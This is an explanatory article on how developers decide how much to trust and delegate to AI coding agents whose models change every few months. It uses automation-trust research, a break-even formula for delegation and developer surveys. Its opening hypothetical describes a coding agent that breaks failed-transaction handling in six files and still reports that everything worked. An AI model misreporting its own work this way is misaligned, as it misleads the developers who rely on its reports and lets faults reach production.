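# How developers calibrate trust in AI coding tools that change every few months

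## What it means to trust a coding tool the right amount

AI coding tools write, edit and test software from instructions in ordinary language. Many times a day, developers decide which work to give a tool and how closely to check the results, and both decisions depend on what they believe the tool can do. Those beliefs go out of date quickly because the companies behind the tools put a new AI model into them every month or two. Trusting a tool the right amount is usually called calibrated trust, which means that a developer's trust matches how often the tool succeeds on the kind of task at hand.

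An imaginary developer maintains a payments service. In late April 2026 she gave her tool, then running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, a large refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. About 200 files accessed the database directly, and she wanted them all to use a new library instead. The tool converted the files but mishandled failed transactions in six of them, and it reported that everything worked. She found the fault two days later and discarded the whole change. By October the tool runs Claude Opus 5.5 and the refactoring is still not done. If she tries again and the tool fails in the same way, she loses another two days, or misses the fault and ships it. Doing the work by hand could waste three weeks on something the tool can now do, and she would have no way of knowing.

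### From completing lines to finishing tasks

In 2021, the year GitHub Copilot appeared, an AI assistant proposed the next line or a short function while the developer typed, and the developer could read the proposal in a few seconds. A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's loop as gathering context, acting and verifying, with each result feeding into the next step. If told to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The model itself only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it tools, instructions and permissions, and turns its text into actions. The agent can work across the whole project and use the same command line as the developer,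 whereas an inline assistant sees only the current file.

The jobs have grown too. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic says that in its testing this model, its most capable on general release, ran loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents (agents that each take on part of a job), sometimes more than a thousand. A vendor's account of its best runs is a poor guide to ordinary ones, but the trend toward larger jobs is clear enough. In 2021 a decision to trust the tool covered a line that the developer had just read, while today it can cover dozens of actions and thousands of changed lines, most of them made while she was busy with something else.

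### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers developed a vocabulary for trust in automation long before AI wrote code, by studying autopilots, ships and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three problems. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. These terms apply readily to software. A review bot that regularly flags healthy code leads to disuse just as a faulty alarm does, and a manager who sends every ticket to an agent while leaving nobody time to read the output is committing something close to abuse.

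Seven years later Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed what researchers had learned about why people end up in one error or the other. Their cases run in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For coding tools the matching errors are over-reliance, which means delegating work that the tool does too poorly, and under-reliance, which means withholding work that it does well enough. (Delegation is handing a task to an agent instead of doing it oneself.)

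Trust and reliance are distinct in this literature. Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the automation. Someone who trusts the automation must still form an intention to use it, and many practical obstacles can get in the way. They may leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A developer who expects her agent to rename a variable correctly may rename it herself because typing the request takes longer. Her colleague may expect little from the agent but accept its code anyway late on a Friday. Counts of accepted suggestions therefore measure reliance, and treating them as a measure of trust would underestimate the first developer's trust and overestimate her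 colleague's.

The people who trust automation most don't necessarily calibrate their trust badly. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the rest. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can currently do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

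Lee and See divide appropriate trust into parts, and a person can get one part right and another wrong. One part, calibration, is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. If a developer expects nine in ten of her agent's small bug fixes to pass review and nine in ten do, her trust is calibrated for that kind of task. If only six in ten pass, she trusts the agent too much.

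Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an agent succeeds on 95% of library upgrades, 60% of medium-sized features and 15% of migrations that cross several services. A developer who thinks the agent is mostly reliable might estimate 65%, 55% and 50%. If she has equal numbers of each task, her average expectation is exactly correct, because both sets of figures average just under 57%. But that average is little help in deciding whether to give the agent the next task. She will still do upgrades by hand that it would have finished, and give it migrations that it will probably fail.

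Trust has high functional specificity when a person judges particular functions of the automation separately, and low functional specificity when one judgement covers the whole system. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers, then watched them work with an AI coding tool, and found low functional specificity. The participants trusted security-critical code about as much as boilerplate, the standard scaffolding that projects reuse. None of them put a security requirement into a first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The sample is too small, and relied too much on personal referrals, to show how common this is, but it does show that knowing where the danger lies is not enough to make a developer treat that code differently.

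Specificity also has a temporal side, which is whether trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. For example, a model can hold only so much text at once, so as that space fills up during a long session, Claude Code compresses the earlier conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start may get lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file. A developer with high temporal specificity would trust the agent less to respect "leave the billing tables alone" in the third hour than in the first ten minutes, unless she had written the rule into that file. Over months, she would also adjust her trust as the model changed.

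### The upper limit of reliable use

The developer with the waiting refactoring wants to know her agent's upper limit of reliable use, which is the hardest work of a given kind on which it still succeeds often enough for the stakes and the available checks. That limit changes with the tool, the kind of work, the stakes and the checks.

The kind of task matters because AI models have uneven, or "jagged", capabilities: they do some hard tasks well and fail at similar or easier ones. If a human colleague fixes a concurrency bug beautifully, it is reasonable to expect that a simple configuration change will go fine. That inference is much weaker with an agent. Results can differ even between tests with the same label. Anthropic's comparison table lists both FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 as "agentic coding", but Claude Opus 5.5 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the first, by 45.5% to 42.8%,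 and loses to it on the second, by 62.3% to 65.5%. Gaps of three points may be partly noise. Upgrades also improve some capabilities more than others, and this effect is harder to attribute to chance. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the FrontierCode score rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, while the rubric score on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%.

The codebase matters because the agent checks its work with whatever checks the project provides. An agent that edits until the tests pass gets no warning of faults the tests don't cover. Nobody had written tests for failed transactions in the payments service, so the April run could pass every test and still leave the system broken. In a well-tested codebase, the same model doing the same refactoring might have caught the fault and repaired it.

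How much a developer should trust a coding agent depends on both the stakes of the work and the checks on it. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's changes contains a fault. That rate is fine for a throwaway script but far too high for code that moves money, if the faults go unnoticed. If tests and a review together catch nine out of ten faults, one change in a hundred carries a hidden fault, even if the model hasn't improved. A developer can therefore raise the amount of trust that is justified by building better checks, and can lower it by accident when she moves a trusted agent from a prototype to production. Summary measures such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate) average over these differences.

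*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies trust by autonomy and persistence. On the autonomy axis, trust is assistive when a person remains the main decision-maker, and delegated when the agent itself changes code, runs tools or opens requests to merge its work. On the persistence axis, process trust concerns repeated rounds of generating, testing and revising, and propagated trust concerns output that outlives the session and that other people or agents build on. In one example, a patch fixes a failing test. If the developer reads the patch first, it has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and she will catch it if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch unread, the most important questions are how bad a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it before production. The taxonomy is conceptual, and nobody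 has yet tested whether developers' judgements follow it.

### A year of releases

All of this would be manageable if the tool did not change. The table lists the main general and coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released over about a year, with the day of the month in brackets. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The November 2026 entries come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a third-party list of software versions. OpenAI's dates are when each model reached the API, the interface for outside programs. This can be later than the product launch. For example, OpenAI (2026) launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, nineteen days before its API date.

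| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI (API) |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex (13) |
| Dec 2025 | – | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4), GPT-5.2 (11) |
| Jan 2026 | – | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (24) |
| Mar 2026 | – | GPT-5.4 (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) |
| Apr 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16) | GPT-5.5 (24) |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 (28) | – |
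| Jun 2026 | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | – |
| Jul 2026 | Opus 5 (24) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9) |
| Aug 2026 | – | – |
| Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) |
| Oct 2026 | Haiku 5.5 (7) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) |
| Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 (9) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic released a new top Opus model every 42 to 73 days. Models can also change or become unavailable between launches. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored it on 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, fixed a bug on the 25th that had degraded its reading of images, advised users with image inputs to rerun their evaluations, and released GPT-6.1 Sol on the 29th. By then, a developer who had tested how well GPT-6 Sol checked web page layouts before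 the fix had results for a faulty version of a model that already had a successor. Default settings change too. GPT-5 used "medium" reasoning effort by default, while GPT-5.1 used "none". Developers may also get a response from a different model than the one they selected. In most Claude applications, requests that trigger Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8, which was released in May.

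So evidence about a tool goes out of date while the developer is still gathering it. If she has one job a month on the scale of the refactoring, she gets one or two attempts per version. An agent that succeeds only half the time will succeed twice in a row in a quarter of cases, so two good results are weak evidence that it is reliable. Pooling results across versions gives her more data, but mostly about models she no longer uses. Sorting the results by kind of task, as good resolution and specificity require, leaves even fewer for each kind. She also cannot always keep using a version whose limits she has learned. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes a notice that OpenAI plans, with some exceptions, to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from Codex, its coding agent, on 23 December, less than six months after release.

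Other people's results only partly fill the gap. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic quotes a customer who says the model handled large codebase changes that the team would normally have split into much smaller pieces. Anthropic also credits Fable 5.2 with helping its own engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Both sound like the waiting refactoring, so April's verdict may be out of date. But the vendor picked these successes, which come from codebases she has never seen, and didn't report how many attempts failed.

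Some of what she learned in April will stay useful longer than the rest. Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance, meaning what the automation has done, from trust based on process, meaning how it works. A new model immediately makes the performance record doubtful. Her knowledge of the process lasts longer, provided she worked out why the agent failed. If it lost her instructions when the harness compressed a long session, a newer model or a rule in the project file may fix that. If it failed because no test covered failed transactions, the same gap will still be there when she uses Opus 5.5 in October, unless she or the model writes the missing tests.

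## Deciding whether to hand over a task

Even if the developer knew exactly how often Opus 5.5 succeeds at refactorings like hers, she couldn't decide from that figure alone, because a 50% success rate is high enough for some tasks and far too low for others. She needs to compare it with the break-even success rate, above which delegating the task is better than doing it by hand.

### The break-even success rate

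She can roughly estimate that rate by counting everything in minutes of her own time. The model below illustrates this with made-up numbers for a two-hour task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time to do the task by hand | 120 |
| b | Time to brief the agent | 10 |
| v | Time to check the result | 20 |
| p | Chance that the agent succeeds | varies |
| d | Chance that she catches a failure | 0.9 |
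| r | Time to repair a failure she catches | 120 |
| L | Loss from a failure she misses | 600 or 6,000 |

By hand, the task costs T. If she delegates it, she pays for the briefing and the checking whatever happens. She pays more only if the agent fails, which has probability 1 − p. In that case she either catches the failure and repairs it, or misses it and bears the loss. On average, delegating costs

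b + v + (1 − p)[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

where the square bracket is the average cost of a failure. Delegating is the cheaper choice when this total is less than T. Subtracting b + v from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the highest failure rate she can afford, and the break-even success rate is one minus that:

p* = 1 − (T − b − v)/[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

A success saves her 120 − 10 − 20 = 90 minutes. If she loses 600 minutes to a missed failure, she loses an average of 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 600 = 168 minutes per failure, and p* is 1 − 90/168, or about 0.46. She comes out ahead even with an agent that fails half the time. If she loses 6,000 minutes to a missed failure, the average loss rises to 708 minutes and p* to about 0.87, although the agent, the task and her skill at checking are the same.

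Better checks bring the required success rate back down. Suppose she doubles her checking time to 40 minutes and now catches 99% of failures instead of 90%. Each success saves her only 70 minutes, but with L = 6,000 the average loss from a failure drops from 708 minutes to 179, so p* falls from 0.87 to 0.61. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is now worth using.

If briefing and checking take longer than the task itself, p* is above 1 and she should do the task by hand even if the agent is perfect. This is why people still rename variables themselves. If she catches every failure, and repairing one means doing the whole task by hand, the formula simplifies to p* = (b + v)/T, which in the example is 30/120, or one in four.

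The waiting refactoring would take her about fifteen working days. If she needed two days to brief the agent and check its work, and was sure to catch any failure, it would be worth letting the agent try at any chance of success above 2/15, or 13%. If she would miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure took sixty working days to put right, the threshold would be about 33%. Both thresholds are surprisingly low because a long task leaves a lot of time to save, so trying the agent can be worthwhile at odds that would be too poor for a short task. But agents are also more likely to fail at long tasks, and nobody can be sure of catching every fault in 200 changed files in a day or two.

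The model also makes working by hand look better than it is, because it leaves out the developer's own mistakes. If these take up half an hour of her time on average, T should include that half hour.

### What an outdated belief costs

A wrong estimate of p leads to the wrong decision about delegating only when it falls on the opposite side of the threshold p* from the true value. With L = 600, the developer delegates whether she thinks the agent succeeds 60% or 95% of the time, although the higher estimate may tempt her to check its work less.

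The first case is under-reliance, again with L = 600. She remembers a model that succeeded 40% of the time, so she expects delegating to take 30 + 0.6 × 168 = 131 minutes and does the task by hand in 120. The new model actually succeeds 80% of the time, so delegating would have taken 64 minutes. She loses 56 minutes on every such task because her belief is outdated.

Suppose that L is 6,000 and she believes the agent succeeds 90% of the time, perhaps because it did so on easier work. She expects to spend 101 minutes if she delegates, so she does. If the true rate is 60%, she will spend an average of 30 + 0.4 × 708 = 313 minutes, 193 more than if she did the work by hand.

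These errors also differ in how easily she can notice them. In 25 tasks at the 60% rate, she should expect about fifteen successes, nine failures that she catches and one that she misses. Leaving out the missed failure, the tasks take her 75 minutes each on average, well below 120, so delegation appears to save time until the missed fault surfaces. The nine failures can warn her if she compares them with the two or three she should have expected. Under-reliance gives her no warning, because each task takes the two hours she budgeted.

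### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each task as a separate choice, so it leaves out the value of what she learns about the agent by trying it. In the under-reliance example, delegating looked only 11 minutes worse than working by hand, even on her pessimistic estimate. Five attempts would take about 54 extra minutes on that estimate. If she concluded from them that the true rate was 80%, delegating the next task alone would save her 56 minutes. A probe task, one given to a tool mainly to find out whether the tool can do it, can therefore be worth delegating below the break-even rate. The argument is much weaker at L = 6,000, unless she can try the agent somewhere a missed fault does no damage.

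Another omission is the time the agent takes. Those minutes count as her time if she watches it work, but they hardly count if she does something else meanwhile, and she can then run several agents in parallel. If each task takes her 30 minutes to brief and check, she can handle at most sixteen in an eight-hour day, however many agents she has. Most people seem to be far below that limit. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% described a workflow with a single agent.

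Delegating could improve or weaken her own skills. A developer who writes the code herself also learns the codebase, which makes her later checks faster and more reliable. If she delegates everything, v may gradually rise and d fall without her noticing. But in Stack Overflow's annual survey (2025), 63% of those who rated the effects of agents agreed that agents had sped up their learning of new technologies or codebases. In answer to another question, 20% said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving.

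Enjoyment can also count for or against handing over a task. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) studied "vibe coding", a loose style of building software by talking to an AI model, through 134 social media posts, more than 5,000 comments and 11 interviews. Flow and joy were important reasons for working this way, and trust in the AI helped people stay in flow. For these developers, stopping to check the AI's work takes time and also interrupts that flow. Other people enjoy writing the code themselves and would lose that enjoyment by delegating it, even if the agent never failed.

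Finally, the formula assumes that every loss falls on the developer who makes the decision. In practice, a missed fault may harm a customer or the colleague on call that night, while the developer's name is on the change. Accountability makes her count those losses as her own, but the formula has no term for how accountable she feels.

### How much autonomy developers say they would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, measured some of these missing terms among 448 developers at Microsoft. They studied whether developers think AI should do a task, setting aside whether it can. Respondents wrote in their own words where they most wanted AI to help over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models placed 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale. Two researchers recoded a sample, and their results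 closely matched the models'.

At level 1 the AI has no role, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3 it does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it acts on its own. The typical answer was level 3. In 74% of answers, developers wanted at least the right to approve the work before it took effect, while 10% of answers were level 4 and 16% were level 5.

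Developers' willingness to give AI more autonomy depended on the kind of task. Compared with ordinary development work, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, review and security, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. Developers were happy for AI to generate tests, run security scans or draft documentation, but they wanted the final say on code reviews and on security assessments before a merge. Many wanted no AI at all in mentoring.

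Much of this fits the break-even formula. Testing and review already include checking, so AI mistakes there are more likely to be caught, an explanation Choudhuri and colleagues also suggest. Respondents saw bad design decisions as hard to reverse, so L is large. But the importance developers assigned to a task had no detectable effect on how much autonomy they would accept. This may be because important work increases both the harm from a mistake and the benefit of finishing sooner.

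The formula leaves out identity, but the more a developer identified with a task, the less autonomy they accepted from AI. One wanted only suggestions "because I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems". For each standard deviation of extra accountability, the odds of letting AI produce the work, instead of only suggesting, were 18% lower. Accountability had no clear effect on the later step of letting AI decide without sign-off. At that step, identity lowered the odds by 22% and a more demanding task raised them by 20%. The last result is a little worrying, since overloaded developers may be giving up their approval on tasks that are hard to get right.

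The task categories, attitudes and experience that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explain only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, compared with 49% when the model also accounts for differences between individual developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) also found that the autonomy people say they grant varies more between developers than between activities. At Microsoft, people with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether experience taught them what the tools can handle or whether being willing to hand work over led them to gain more experience.

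The answers are also older than the paper. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, dates them to July 2025. Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 of the 860 valid responses because the written answers contained too little to classify, so the 448 who remain may hold stronger opinions than other developers. All of them described what they would like, which could be quite different from what they actually hand over.

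### What experienced developers hand over

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour more directly in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others about their most recent task and their general experience. All the participants had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers found the survey respondents through AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, to reach people who were keen on the tools.

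They then counted how many respondents described an agent as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task. The table gives a selection.

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Scaffolding and boilerplate | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
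| General refactoring | 18 | 3 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning or architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Getting code right first time, with no changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The Microsoft developers made a similar distinction. Both groups readily delegated testing and documentation to AI but were wary of letting it design systems. The disagreement about planning arises partly because planning can involve different tasks. Some of Huang and colleagues' respondents used an agent to challenge their ideas or find blind spots, which is very different from letting it choose the architecture.

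"Unsuitable" in the table can mean that the agent usually fails, or that it usually succeeds but a failure would do too much damage, so the table isn't a list of what agents could and couldn't do. In the example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is above the break-even rate when L is 600 and below it when L is 6,000. High-stakes work probably has its 0 to 8 score mostly for the second reason. A better new model may quickly solve the first problem, but the second requires better checks or very high reliability.

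The observed developers limited the damage from failures by staying closely involved in the work. Nine of the 13, all working within their expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their expertise did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the architecture. Two developers had plans with 70 or more steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Small steps require more briefing and checking, but a mistake has less time to spread and takes less time to undo.

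The most relevant evidence for the payments developer is mixed. One respondent avoided agents for "complicated, many-step, boundary-crossing changes across codebases", which describes her refactoring fairly well, and big tasks in general scored 1 to 7. But one observed developer said he had moved a project to React, a library for building interfaces, in three days instead of about two weeks, and didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Huang and colleagues suggest the move may have worked because React is so common and the existing code gave the agent a structure to follow. Her library is new to the codebase, but the 200 files are probably much alike, so once she has converted a few by hand, the agent would have a pattern to follow too.

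The most serious problem with the table is its age. The developers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and Huang and colleagues warn that some tasks may belong in the other column with newer tools. One respondent had already noticed a change, saying that "a few months ago" tasks had to be pretty small to get good results, but that newer models handled larger ones surprisingly well. Anyone who still delegates by the 2025 list is acting on the kind of outdated belief that wasted 56 minutes per task in the example.

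### Low trust and heavy use

Far more developers answer Stack Overflow's annual surveys, but they are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through the site's own channels. The 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

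In that Stack Overflow survey, 79% of those who answered a question about current use said they used AI tools in their development process (47.1% daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly or infrequently). On a separate question, only 33% said they trusted the accuracy of the tools' output as part of their development workflow (3.1% "highly" and 29.6% "somewhat"), while 26.1% somewhat distrusted it and 19.6% highly distrusted it.

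Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put developers' trust in AI at 29%, down from 40%, though the published answers add up to 33%. Some of the apparent fall may be due to a change in the question. Stack Overflow acknowledges in *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) that the 2025 question had a new neutral option, which took answers from the others.

A year later the picture appeared to have reversed. In its 2026 survey, with 30,903 responses, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But it had changed the question. It now asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", again followed by "as part of your workflow", and offered a different set of answers:

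| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes every answer that expresses trust under any condition. A developer who always checks AI code could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing her mind. The two headline figures therefore can't show how much trust rose.

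The question on use also changed in 2026, from using AI in the development process to using "AI tools or AI agents" at work, and people answered by choosing from a list of tool types. Stack Overflow reports that 80% used AI for at least an hour a day. The smaller April survey gives a better comparison for agents, because it repeated the 2025 question about using them at work. The share who used them rose from 31% to 59%, while the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%. This suggests some growth in confidence, although the 1,100 people in April may differ from the tens of thousands who answered in 2025. Even so, Stack Overflow found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

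It is easier to understand why developers rely heavily on tools they don't trust when checking the output is quick. Suppose a one-hour task takes five minutes to brief and five minutes to check, and the checks catch every failure, after which the developer does the task by hand. Delegating then saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 10/60, or about 17%, of the time. With an agent that succeeds only 40% of the time, the developer spends an average of 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes per task, so she can truthfully say she doesn't trust its accuracy and still save 14 minutes per task by using it.

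Huang and colleagues' respondents fit this description. They felt they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, yet on average they rated agents 4.7 out of 6 for suitability to the task they had just done. Developers also choose where to use the tools, while a survey question about trust covers all the output at once. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, among people who ruled AI out for at least one kind of work, 76% ruled it out for deployment and monitoring and 29% for writing code. Faulty code often fails a test within minutes, but a bad deployment may reach customers before anyone notices.

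Ease of checking only partly explains why developers hand over tasks. Some employers require the tools, and developers can misjudge how much time the tools save. Habit and trust may also reinforce each other. Stack Overflow (2026) notes that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily use may build trust, but people who trust a tool also have more reason to use it daily.

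Checking is often harder than it looks. The most common complaint in 2025, from 66% of those who answered, was about solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code takes more time. Code that is almost right is the hardest kind to check because a quick look can miss its faults. Suppose that the five-minute check on the one-hour task misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure takes 600 minutes to deal with. The break-even success rate rises from 17% to 56%, and using the agent that succeeds 40% of the time now takes 78 minutes on average. A developer who doesn't know about the missed faults would still believe she was saving time.

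## How experience turns into a belief about the tool's limits

To use the break-even formula, a developer has to estimate the agent's chance of success from the results she has seen. Usually she has seen only a handful, many of them from an older model or from other kinds of task. In the simplest case, with only one kind of task, statistics provides an ideal way to combine the results, which is a useful standard for judging how people actually make their estimates.

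### Counting successes and failures

Suppose that each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, always with the same unknown chance of success. A learner with no idea what that chance is might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate after some attempts is then

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

This is the Beta–Bernoulli update. The prior acts like two imaginary attempts, one success and one failure, and real results gradually outweigh it. A learner with firmer views starts with more imaginary attempts. If she expects a 70% success rate, with the confidence of having watched ten attempts, she starts with seven imaginary successes and three failures.

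A new model breaks the assumption that the tool's chance of success stays the same. One remedy is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one. The table gives estimates for a new version of a tool whose old version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Results with the new version | Old results count fully | Old results count a fifth | Old results dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
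| 2 successes in 2 attempts | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 successes in 10 attempts | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

For example, if each old attempt counts a fifth as much as a new one, the ten old attempts count as two, with 0.6 successes, and the last estimate is (0.6 + 8 + 1)/(2 + 10 + 2) = 0.69. The choice of weight matters most just after a release, when developers have made few attempts with the new version. If the new version succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts, the estimates would all lie between 0.75 and 0.80, but few developers make 100 attempts at one kind of task before the next model arrives.

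If the tool has not improved, all twenty results describe the same tool and 0.55 is the right estimate. Counting the old results at a fifth of their weight then overestimates the success rate by 14 points, and dropping them overestimates it by 20. Whether this error changes the developer's decision to delegate depends on the break-even rate. In the earlier example with high stakes and 40 minutes of checking, that rate was 0.61, so a developer who counts all the results equally works by hand, and one who discounts or drops the old results delegates. If the true rate is 0.55, delegating wastes about 10 minutes per task. If the tool has improved to 0.75, working by hand wastes about 25 minutes per task.

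A developer who drops old results also loses the good ones. If the old version succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, starting over would cut her estimate of the tool's success rate from 0.83 to 0.50 on release day. She might then take back work that the tool, if unchanged, still does well.

The results are evidence of whether the tool has changed, so she doesn't have to fix the weight in advance. Suppose she thinks the new version is equally likely to have the same success rate as the old one or a new rate unrelated to it. Going from 3 successes in 10 to 8 in 10 is about 5.4 times as likely if the rates are unrelated as if they are the same. She should therefore be 84% sure that the rate has changed, and her estimate of the new version's success rate, averaged over both possibilities, should be 72%.

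The payments developer has much less evidence. She has seen one attempt at her refactoring, in April, and it failed. Counted at full weight, that failure gives an estimated success rate of 1/3, which is the break-even rate for the refactoring if she would miss one failure in ten. Any discount for the old model's age raises the estimate and makes trying again worthwhile. But one result is weak evidence, and most of that 1/3 comes from the uniform prior. If she had started out as pessimistic as someone who had watched the agent succeed once in ten attempts, the April failure would bring her estimate to 1/11, or 9%, which is below even the 13% she would need if she caught every failure. So her decision depends on her prior, and the most obvious place to get one is the agent's record on other tasks.

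### A map of where the tool works

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans focuses on how far an AI's record on some tasks should count for others. His model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. Its expected error is small near these points and largest in the middle of a gap. Because the gaps vary at random, so does the AI's reliability.

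Delegating a task is worthwhile if the tool's expected error on it is below the user's tolerance, which is higher when the stakes are low or the work is easy to check. This is much like the break-even rule. A user who knew the expected error on each task would delegate only those where it was below their tolerance, and could benefit even from a poor tool. Without that knowledge, a user who must choose between using the tool for everything and not using it at all has to go by its average error.

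A user's experience of the tool can be worse than its average suggests. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A better model is like a bridge with twice as many pylons. The spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. By this reasoning, a user can keep running into surprising failures even as the tool improves everywhere.

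Users can learn the map of a tool's errors by trying tasks. Each attempt is a noisy measurement of the error on that task, and users infer that similar tasks have similar errors. A developer who sees an agent correctly change three database files may expect the same of four, but learns nothing about how it handles a scheduling bug. Gans calculates how quickly uncertainty falls for an idealized experimenter who always tests the task they are least sure about. The rate depends heavily on how many ways tasks can differ. For one moderately rough kind of map, halving the bound on the remaining uncertainty takes about four times as many trials if tasks differ in two dimensions, and about 64 times as many if they differ in ten. This rate is a guaranteed minimum, although Gans calls it a speed limit, so an experimenter with a better strategy might learn faster.

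Few people with real work to finish would test a tool on the tasks where they are least sure of it. Gans's cautious user estimates the tool's error on a task, adds a margin for uncertainty, and delegates the task only if the total is within tolerance. Gans calls the tasks that meet this condition the "perceived safe set."

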